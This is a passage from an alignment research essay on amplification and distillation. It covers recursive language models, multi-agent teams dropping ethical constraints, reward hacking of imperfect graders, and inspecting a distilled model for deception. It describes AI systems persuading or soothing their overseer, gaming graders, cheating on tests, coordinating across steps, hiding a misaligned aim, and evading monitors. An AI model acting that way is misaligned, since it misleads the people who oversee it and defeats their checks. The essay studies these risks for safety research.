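Hubinger argued that a myopic system can solve far-sighted problems. A node can predict the far-sighted plan that a tree of people would produce without optimizing for the plan's success. It remains myopic in the sense he cares about: it doesn't deceive anyone for its own ends. Another participant asked why the node wouldn't also copy deception if the tree it imitates would deceive. Hubinger said that it would, so developers must not have it imitate such a tree. His reply addresses deception that the node might add,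 but if the tree persuades H through its questions or its selection, a perfectly myopic node will reproduce that persuasion.

### Recursive language models

Recursive language models are working examples of such trees. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a root model explores a long prompt through a programming environment and decides when to hand part of the work to another call. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) explains that this helps because a model that reads a very long text in one pass spreads its attention thinly and loses track of how distant passages relate. A recursive model instead reads fragments, calls itself on subquestions and combines the answers into a growing result. It stayed accurate on a test with a million tokens of text, where single-pass models got much worse.

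Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, reduce the mechanism to two commands. "Call" pauses the parent and opens a new context that contains only the subquestion. "Return" discards the child's working and adds only its answer to the parent's context. The child can make its own calls, which creates a stack of paused contexts, and the model receives only the active one.

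They prove that a recursive model whose contexts have length proportional to S can solve any problem that a computer can solve in

2^O(S)

steps, provided S is at least the length of the input. Here O(S) means some constant times S, so doubling the context squares the number of steps. A model that writes everything in a single sequence would need a context that grows exponentially with S to do the same.

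The theorem makes Yudkowsky's argument precise. Each call can be brief and receive only a small piece of the task, while the calls together carry out any search that fits within the time limit, including a search for the answer H is most likely to accept. However, the theorem only establishes what these models can compute, and does not establish what training will make them compute. The construction may also need a stack exponentially deep in S.

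Discarding the child's working also makes its reasoning harder to supervise. H sees a child's answer after it has passed through several parents, and can check how the child reached it only if developers save the discarded text and somebody reads it.

Isolation can also help models generalize to longer problems. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared recursive models with models that see the entire record of a computation. With enough data, both kinds did well on problems like those in training. But the models that saw everything failed on somewhat longer problems, because they had learned shortcuts such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the final answer in the training data. A recursive call can't learn to rely on text it never sees, and the recursive models stayed accurate on much longer problems.

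A node that sees only "How old is the soil survey?" must give the same answer whether H hopes to approve the tram line or reject it, so it can't tailor its reassurance to what H wants to hear. It could still give everyone the same reassurance, and a leading question from its parent would reveal H's hopes.

### One reward for every call

Even perfect isolation offers little protection if developers reward the whole run for its final answer. Suppose a run consists of several calls to one model, in which call i receives question qᵢ and gives answer aᵢ. The trainers give the run a reward R when H accepts the final answer. Policy gradient training then changes the shared weights in proportion to

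R × Σ ∇log π(aᵢ | qᵢ)

where the sum covers every call. Each answer therefore gets credit for H's acceptance, including answers from calls that saw one small question and had no idea that H existed.

If H accepts more reports when the call about the river crossing answers soothingly, training reinforces the soothing answer more often, just as it does when trainers reward that node directly. The call doesn't need to plan or remember anything, because the trainers use H's later decision to reward its earlier answer. In MONA's terms, every later reward now counts toward every earlier step, which myopic training was meant to prevent. The call is isolated while the model is running, but training between runs undoes that isolation.

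Recursion doesn't require developers to train this way. *Recursive Language Models* concentrates on training the root and treats the calls at the bottom as ordinary requests to a language model. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) trains a model to imitate prepared examples with fake sub-calls, so no helper receives a reward based on the final result.

If only the root were rewarded, it could still learn to persuade H through its choice of questions. Suppose the helpers are frozen and completely honest, and the root earns a reward when H accepts its report. It could learn to ask "Which standards does the design meet?" and to stop asking "What could go wrong?" The report would then be reassuring even though every helper answered honestly. If the root and its helpers share weights, habits the root learns may also appear in the helpers. To keep the limit on each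 call, trainers would have to rate each call separately, on both the questions it asks and the answers it gives.

### What agents drop when they split a task

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents built on the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on real cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies, such as Countrywide Financial's settlement over discriminatory lending. In one of the other two, a software team had to build a system that recommends news articles, some of them fake. In the other, it had to build a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

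For the consultancy, the researchers scored each proposal on business value and ethics, meaning how closely it followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business value but worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale for proposals. Some of that gap came from single agents refusing the task, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also scored the teams lower on ethics, at an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

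The transcripts suggest two reasons. When a manager agent split a task, each helper considered only its own part, and any constraint the manager hadn't written into the instructions tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those doing financial projections or web searches didn't. Single agents saw the whole problem and always considered ethics explicitly. In the news task, they mostly paired a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams almost always left these out.

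The other reason was that warnings didn't spread from one agent to another. In the consultancy, agents didn't answer colleagues who raised concerns, and then stopped including them in emails. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal without comment.

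Something similar could happen to the question "What could go wrong?" A node might split it into flooding, ship collisions and compliance with standards. Three helpers would each answer honestly, but nobody would be assigned to ask how old the evidence is. H would receive a reassuring report even though no node tried to reassure H.

The gap isn't the same for every team. The researchers repeated the comparison with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, using scores from 0 to 1.

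| Task | Ethics score of teams compared with single agents, Opus 4.1 | The same, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in two settings. In the third, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed a gap in only some scenarios or in none, although GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both conditions and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team.

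This is indirect evidence about a tree that has to inform H. Shen and colleagues measured whether proposals followed a set of principles, and their closest measure of whether a system misleads people was the share of fake news in a recommendation. They didn't test whether teams are better than single agents at persuading a reader. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also cautions that none of the studies it reviews shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. A team might be exposing flaws that its members already had. Developers of amplification trees face the same uncertainty, though, because their nodes won't be perfectly aligned either.

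### Changing the structure

Christiano's second remedy was to change how the tree is put together, and human institutions offer some support for it. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that institutions divide duties so that people check one another, rather than assuming every member is reliable. The paper proposes doing the same with AI agents by controlling what each can read, so that the agents that verify and evaluate work have different information from the one that produced it. The system enforces this separation, so it doesn't depend on agents following an instruction.

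Shen and colleagues' results are discouraging for simpler changes. They sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with different hierarchies, roles and lines of communication, and the gap didn't depend strongly on any of these. Adding reviewers didn't close the gap. But the reviewers had the same goal as the other agents, and often did little more than run existing tests before approving the work. A checker with its own access to the evidence and no stake in the result might do better.

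In the tram example, such a checker would get the engineering files and the draft report, but wouldn't know whether H hopes to approve the plan. Unlike a checker who saw only the report, it could discover that the report leaves out the survey's date. The tree would then need a rule that the checker's objection must reach H unedited, since a parent node rewarded for a smooth report would have reason to leave it out. Reading these objections takes H's time. If a tree has 1,000 nodes and a checker objects to 2 per cent of their answers, H has 20 objections to read, and any node that sorts or shortens them for H is again choosing what H sees.

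## Whether the limits survive distillation into one model

A tree of 1,000 nodes needs at least 1,000 model calls to answer one question. Distillation avoids most of these calls, but it also removes the nodes. H can no longer rate the risk node, keep its question small or read its reasoning, because M answers the whole question by itself. After distillation, the limits protect H only if training has built them into M.

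### What the loss depends on

Let q be a question and d a measure of how far apart two answers are. Distillation trains M to minimize the loss

L(M) = E[d(M(q), Amp(M)(q))]

where E is an average over the training questions. The trainers hold the tree's answers, Amp(M)(q), fixed during each update, so M can reduce the loss only by changing its own answers.

The rules that the nodes followed affect the loss in this formula only through the tree's answers. Suppose two trees both answer, "The river crossing relies on a soil survey from 1987." In one, trainers rated every step before it had any consequences, and no node knew what soothes H. In the other, a node considered soothing H but decided that H would respond better to a frank answer. If the trees give the same answers to all the training questions, the loss is the same for every possible M, and training from the same starting point produces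 the same model.

The loss also doesn't depend on how M reaches its answers. M might weigh the evidence as the tree did, or it might predict what H will accept. The two methods get the same loss if they produce the same sentences, but they could give different answers to questions the trainers never asked. Suppose M soothes H only on a kind of question that comes up once in 100,000. A test of 10,000 random questions has about a 90 per cent chance of including none of that kind, but about ten would come up in a million questions.

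Limiting what each node optimizes still helps, because M has fewer soothing answers to copy if the tree soothes H less often. The loss is also myopic, as long as the trainers don't reward M for changing the targets of later questions.

### Three ways to distil a tree

Trainers can train M to imitate the tree's final answers, train it to imitate the full reasoning behind them, or have the tree rate M's answers and train M by reinforcement. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried versions of all three methods in *AgentArk*. Five copies of a language model worked on the same problem, criticized one another's reasoning and revised their answers. The researchers then trained single, mostly smaller models on these debates.

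In a pilot study, they found that copying only the final answers could make a model overfit, so that it learned the training tasks without learning a method that worked elsewhere. To copy traces, they trained the model to predict each word of a debater's reasoning from the words before it. For a question q and a trace r₁, …, rₙ that ends in the answer y, the loss is

−Σ log p(rₜ | q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − log p(y | q, r)

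where p is the probability that the model assigns to the next word or to the answer. For reinforcement, they trained a second model on the debates to grade single steps, then trained the student to earn high grades.

The distilled models did 4.8 per cent better on average than ordinary single agents and only slightly worse than the full debate. Reinforcement gave the most consistent gains. All the methods helped more on the kinds of problem the students had trained on (average gains of 4 to 6 per cent) than on other kinds (1 to 3 per cent).

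Luo and colleagues think the benefit of a debate comes mainly from the reasoning it produces, so their method discards the agents' roles and the rules about who reads whose work. That makes sense for mathematics, but in an amplification tree the limits are attached to those roles and rules. They also had the right answers, so they could drop every trace that ended in a wrong one, whereas trainers for the tram line would have only H's approval to judge traces by.

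The table shows how much of each limit the three methods can pass on to M.

| Limit on the nodes | Copying final answers | Copying whole traces | Reinforcement by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| H judges each step | Only through its effect on the answers | M imitates steps that H approved | The tree judges M's whole answer as one step |
| Myopic training | Each question has its own loss | Each word has its own loss, but choosing traces by outcome weakens the limit | Holds if later ratings never reinforce earlier answers |
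| Feedback on reasoning | None | M learns to write approved reasoning | Possible, but M may learn to hide its reasoning |
| Nodes can't model H | Lost | Lost | Lost, and the ratings teach M what H likes |

Training M to copy traces seems to preserve the limits best, since M learns to write out the steps that H approved. But the node that answered "How old is the soil survey?" saw only that question. When M writes the same step in the middle of a long trace, its context also includes H's original request, and M can learn to let the request influence the step.

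The usual way of training language models also weakens the separation between steps. When a model writes a word, it can draw on what it computed at earlier words, so training adjusts the earlier computations to help with later words. M could therefore begin preparing a reassuring conclusion while it is still writing the cost estimate. M would still have no reason to alter the estimate, because the trace fixes what the estimate should say. Engineers can stop the training signal from passing between words. In informal experiments, this reduced performance only slightly in a model with 117 million parameters, but the reduction grew with size in models of up to 1.5 billion.

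What M learns also depends on which traces the trainers keep. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) warns that keeping only clean successes can remove the examples in which an agent notices and repairs a mistake. Suppose a helper writes "Engineers have reviewed the river crossing," a critic asks for the survey's date, and the helper corrects the answer. A filter for clean successes would discard this trace, even though it best teaches M to check for missing evidence.

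A student also reaches situations its teacher never met, because it makes different mistakes. The survey recommends getting the teacher's guidance on the situations the student reaches. In an amplification tree, Amp(M) could correct M's own drafts, but this would require running the tree again.

### Reinforcement by an overseer with gaps

If M can't reproduce what the tree writes, or if the trainers want M to surpass it, they can have the tree score M's answers. In a discussion with Hubinger, Wei Dai argued that this makes the problem much harder, because M can exploit any flaw in the tree's judgment. Hubinger, too, was more sceptical than Christiano about moving away from imitation.

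Recent experiments with automatic graders support this. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain decisions in a setting where its explanations could be scored exactly. Training on the exact score raised that score on held-out cases from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. When the paper used graders with gaps instead, three kinds of gap caused bad behaviour that the graders' own scores didn't reveal, and a fourth did no harm.

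One of these graders checked whether the features that an explanation cited were sufficient for the decision. The model learned to cite eight features when three would have been enough, since a long enough list is almost certain to be sufficient. An overseer who checks only that the facts in a report support its conclusion would encourage similar padding. M could add many true facts about standards and reviews, and the missing survey wouldn't lower its score. Rewarding only outcomes didn't solve the problem in this experiment, because the model then had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps.

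The trainers can't tell from a rising score whether M is informing H better or persuading H better. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with automatic graders, finds that rewards can rise while a growing share of answers exploit the grader. It also argues that no one can identify these answers from the training record alone, even if it includes the model's parameters and gradients, because the same record is consistent with different sets of answers being correct. The trainers need evidence from elsewhere, such as old projects whose problems are now known.

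Critics can supply some of that evidence, but the overseer still has to believe them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a side experiment that rewarded a critic for convincing an AI judge of the correct verdict on a solution. The critic improved, but slowly, which the researchers took as a sign that convincing the judge of the truth was difficult. A node in the tree could find the survey, and M could still get a high score because the survey doesn't convince the judge.

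### How the first recursive language model learned from traces

A tree can survive distillation into one model. *Recursive Language Models* describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make its own recursive calls by imitating a much larger one, Qwen3-Coder-480B. Running the large model on 750 tasks produced 2,250 candidate traces, and removing those that scored zero or took only one turn left 1,072.

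They then made each turn of the root model a separate training example, with everything the root had received so far as the input and its next output as the target. They removed turns too long for the student and repaired common formatting mistakes, such as the large model's misuse of the final-answer marker in 16 per cent of turns. After 48 hours of computing on an H100 chip, the trained model's performance as a recursive model improved by a median of 28 per cent across four benchmarks.

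Because the student still makes calls, developers can still restrict what each call sees and read what it returns. This doesn't save the compute needed to run a tree, but developers don't have to rely on M having learned limits they can no longer enforce. H would still depend on the training of the ordinary model that answers the calls at the bottom.

Filtering lets outcomes influence training even when the training is pure imitation. A trace stayed in the data partly because of its final score, so that score affected which early turns the student copied. Here the score came from a benchmark and favoured better answers. Suppose trainers instead filtered by H's approval, starting with equal numbers of blunt and soothing traces. If H approves at the end of half the blunt traces and four fifths of the soothing ones, soothing traces make up 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or 62 per cent, of what remains.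 M still learns to imitate each step separately, but a larger share of those steps are now soothing.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers. It learned from texts of up to 64,000 tokens and improved on harder tasks with up to a million tokens. A habit of asking reassuring subquestions might carry over to larger problems just as easily as this capability did.

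### The task and only the task

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky describes the underlying difficulty as getting a model that does a task "and only" that task. Developers can train M until its answers match the tree's, but matching answers can't establish that M's reasoning serves no other purpose.

Compression makes the difficulty worse. M has to do in one call what took the tree a thousand calls, so it can't repeat all the tree's steps and needs shortcuts. Predicting which answer H will accept may be a shortcut that takes little compute if H accepted most of the answers in the training data. Ngo's argument that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition applies here too, because M could plan freely and still give the answers that training rewards.

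One commenter on Christiano's agenda expected distilled agents, once capable enough, to behave like maximizers of the short-term reward they get from their overseer. If such agents reason that their decisions are linked to similar decisions at other steps, they may coordinate. An agent might accept a slightly lower rating now to make H more relaxed, reasoning that the agent at the previous step did the same for it.

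Suppose, for illustration, that slanting an answer lowers its own rating by 0.05 but raises the next answer's rating by 0.2. If every step slants its answer, each rating is 0.15 higher than if none did. But whatever the previous step did, an honest answer is rated 0.05 higher than a slanted one, so myopic training pushes each step toward honesty. Christiano similarly replied that training would select against a policy that tried to raise its own future reward.

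His reply covers the training updates but not every choice developers make. If they train several models and keep the one with the highest average rating, the model that always slants beats the honest one by 0.15. Developers routinely compare models this way, and a tree trained myopically at every step would need a different rule for choosing between versions of M.

Christiano also accepted that an agent might coordinate across steps only where this makes no difference in training, or might behave well until it has a chance to misbehave. He saw no important difference between such an agent and any other with a hidden aim. The commenter worried that the agent could spend 99 per cent of its thinking on being helpful and hide the other 1 per cent, which would look for a chance to act on its real aim. He thought that finding the 1 per cent would require a complete understanding of the model's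 reasoning.

### What a student inherits

Experiments with smaller models show that two models can give nearly identical answers but have different abilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on English and Korean and a second, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the first model to match the oracle's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they later trained both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster because it had retained knowledge of Korean that its behaviour no longer showed.

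A student that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The researchers got similar results with arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division. The method also worked with imperfect teachers. When the researchers suppressed a skill in a model and distilled that model into a fresh one, the fresh model was usually much slower to relearn the skill.

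If each round continues training from the same weights, M may give the tree's plain answers while keeping the skill at persuasion that it picked up from human writing, and later training on H's approval could bring the skill back quickly. Starting from random weights might produce a model without that skill, but only if the tree's answers don't display it.

Starting afresh in every round would be very expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise. They damaged the old weights θ by mixing in random noise N,

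θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

and then repaired the model by distillation. A larger α, which ranges from 0 to 1, makes the removal more thorough but the repair more costly, and β sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

But trainers would first have to suppress persuasion in the teacher. As with filtering the training data, this is much harder for persuasion than for a separate subject such as Korean.

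Distillation can pass on traits as well as abilities. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, but a student model trained on the sequences sometimes showed a preference for cats too. If this effect, called subliminal learning, extended to persuasion, a tree that tends to soothe H could pass on that tendency through answers that contain nothing soothing.

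Later work makes this look less likely. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on a kind of training called LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding instructions. A student trained with the default instructions of Qwen, a family of language models, mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 per cent of its answers about favourites, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. When asked without those instructions, the same student mentioned wolves in 12.9 per cent.

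The default instructions were ordinary. A trait that appears under the instructions M trained with may be almost invisible under others, so the trainers would have to test M with the same instructions that H's helpers will use, as well as with a separate set of test prompts. Neither team tested whether a habit of persuading people could spread in this way.

Copying traces carries a more ordinary risk, because a trace can reach a good answer and still contain bad reasoning. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) told a model to cheat on programming tasks by writing code for particular tests instead of solving the problem. They took ten solutions per task and kept only those that didn't cheat, which left 146 examples, then trained the model on these without the instruction to cheat.

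The model cheated more after training, although every solution it had learned from was honest. Half of the traces mentioned the tests, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them. The researchers think training reinforced this way of thinking along with the honest solutions. Training on the same data also increased cheating in GPT-4o. It reduced cheating in GPT-4.1, which had cheated a lot to begin with, but by less than training that kept the original instruction in place.

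Distilling a tree could repeat these steps by accident. A node might be asked "What should we stress so that the council feels comfortable?", consider some soothing sentences, and then mention the survey in its answer. If H keeps the trace because the answer is honest, and the trainers drop the node's question, M learns to consider the council's comfort even when nobody asks about it. Training M on only the final answer might avoid this. A reader of the study expected this to remove most of the effect, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that the test would be valuable but hadn't run it.

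Trainers may therefore face a trade-off. Final answers carry less of the reasoning behind them, good or bad. M learns more of the tree's method from traces, but it can also learn from them to think about persuading H.

### Having the tree inspect its successor

Since the loss can't show how M reasons, supporters of amplification want the tree to examine M as well as train it. Hubinger describes two versions. Under intermittent oversight, Amp(M) inspects M each time the trainers update the tree that M is imitating. It looks for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using transparency tools and inputs designed to provoke such behaviour. If it finds any, the developers can repair M or start again.

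Relaxed adversarial training makes the inspection part of the loss. With P(M) for the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) estimates after examining M, the new loss is roughly

L(M) + λP(M)

where λ sets how much the estimate counts. The adversary's task is "relaxed" because it doesn't have to construct a complete input that makes M misbehave. It can describe a whole class of situations, such as reports on projects whose faults take ten years to appear, or set some of M's internal signals directly and see what M would do. To use the method against persuasion, the trainers would have to count a misled H as a catastrophe.

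Intermittent oversight has to notice deception soon after it begins, because the model may then start hiding it. The overseer's advantage is that it is always at least as strong as the tree that M was trained to imitate. But M may become stronger than the tree by compressing what the tree does, and Hubinger notes that M has to compress to be competitive. Even a stronger overseer may miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

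The more often training produces a persuasive model, the more reliable the inspection must be. Suppose the inspection catches nine in ten persuasive models and wrongly rejects one in twenty of the others. Only about 1 per cent of the models that pass will be persuasive if training produces one persuasive model in ten, but almost half will be if it produces nine in ten.

Putting the inspection into the loss strongly pushes M to pass it, which M could do by becoming safer or by exploiting what the inspection misses. The graders with gaps show how such exploitation can happen. Hubinger nonetheless saw advantages in training on the inspection signal, because he expected models to be hard to understand unless training pushed them to be transparent. He also doubted that keeping the inspection out of the loss would prevent much gaming, since a model with its own aims might try to fool it anyway.

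Hubinger was relying on training to change M gradually, so that an earlier model with helpers could always oversee the next one. Wei Dai pointed out that people sometimes see where a process is heading and jump straight to the result, so a future training method might do the same. Hubinger also expected the human to stop being involved fairly soon, leaving M to consult copies of M, which may miss the same problems.

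Christiano proposes combining several methods to deal with the hidden 1 per cent. The overseer could share M's weights or internal signals, so that it can use the same information as M to find an opportunity to misbehave before M does. It could also search M for the calculation that decides whether to misbehave. Christiano thinks this is hard but doesn't require understanding everything in the model. Training only improves M's performance on training questions, so an unnoticed harmful aim would have to be tied to machinery that M uses for its ordinary work, and the overseer could look for it there.

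### How much an inspection has to understand

The overseer doesn't need to recognize every form of deception if it can confirm a simpler property that rules deception out. Hubinger suggests myopia, meaning that M chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a tree of people would write, and not by the answer's consequences. Behavioural tests can't confirm this because they would have to cover every possible input, so someone has to examine how M computes its answers.

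For persuasion, such a check would show that M isn't choosing words for their effect on H, but M could pass it and still copy soothing answers from the tree.

The methods also require different things from the transparency tools. Intermittent oversight requires a tool that is reliable on a model that hasn't trained against it. Relaxed adversarial training requires an estimate that stays accurate while M is trained to lower it, which is a much stronger requirement. An overseer that shares M's internal signals must be able to interpret them, or it may not be able to use them.

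Researchers can trace a trait inside a model under favourable conditions. In 2026, Nief and colleagues located the animal preferences in the early layers of their student model, at the position of the word "Qwen" in its instructions. Switching on the trained add-on only at that word restored most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere except that word produced very little of it. But the models had 4 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers knew which preference to look for, and the training had concentrated it in a small add-on.

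An overseer examining M would have to find a habit that nobody planted and that may be spread across the whole network. A habit of leaving out facts that H won't miss is also much harder to define than a fondness for wolves. The limit described in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* applies too, since even with a complete record of M's weights, the overseer can't tell which answers inform H without some other knowledge of what a good answer is. Reading a model's written reasoning has also become a weaker substitute for inspecting its internals, as OpenAI reports that its Astra model is harder to monitor than earlier ones. In 2026, the tools could help investigate a suspected fault but were far from able to certify that a large model has no aim beyond its task.

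### Errors over many rounds

Amplification repeats distillation, so a small fault can grow or fade depending on what happens to it in each round. Let bₙ be how much higher than it deserves H rates a typical answer after n rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose each round adds a new bias of 0.01 and multiplies the old one by a factor f:

bₙ₊₁ = f bₙ + 0.01

If the bias starts at zero, a factor of 1.2 raises it to about 0.26 after ten rounds. With a factor of 0.8, it reaches about 0.045 after ten rounds and never exceeds 0.05, because at that level each round removes as much bias as it adds.

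The inspection could determine which of these happens. Suppose the tree magnifies an existing bias by 1.5 as it selects among answers, and the inspection then removes a share c of the magnified bias, so that f = 1.5(1 − c). Then f is 1.2 if the inspection removes a fifth and 0.8 if it removes 47 per cent. An imperfect inspection can therefore keep the bias bounded, as long as it removes more than a third of the magnified bias in each round.

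This expresses the hope behind Christiano's basin of attraction in numbers. But it assumes that the inspection works equally well in every round, even though H's helpers in it are copies of the same biased model. Suppose instead that c starts at 47 per cent and falls by one percentage point for every 0.01 of bias.

| Share of the old bias that the inspection removes | Bias after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
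|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.07 | 0.26 | Off the scale |
| 47 per cent | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 47 per cent at first, falling as the bias grows | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

In the last case, the bias never levels off. After five rounds it is almost the same as in the stable case, and after ten only slightly higher, so developers who measured it early could easily conclude the process was under control. To tell the two cases apart, they would have to measure how much bias the inspection misses, using a check whose helpers don't come from the same chain of models.
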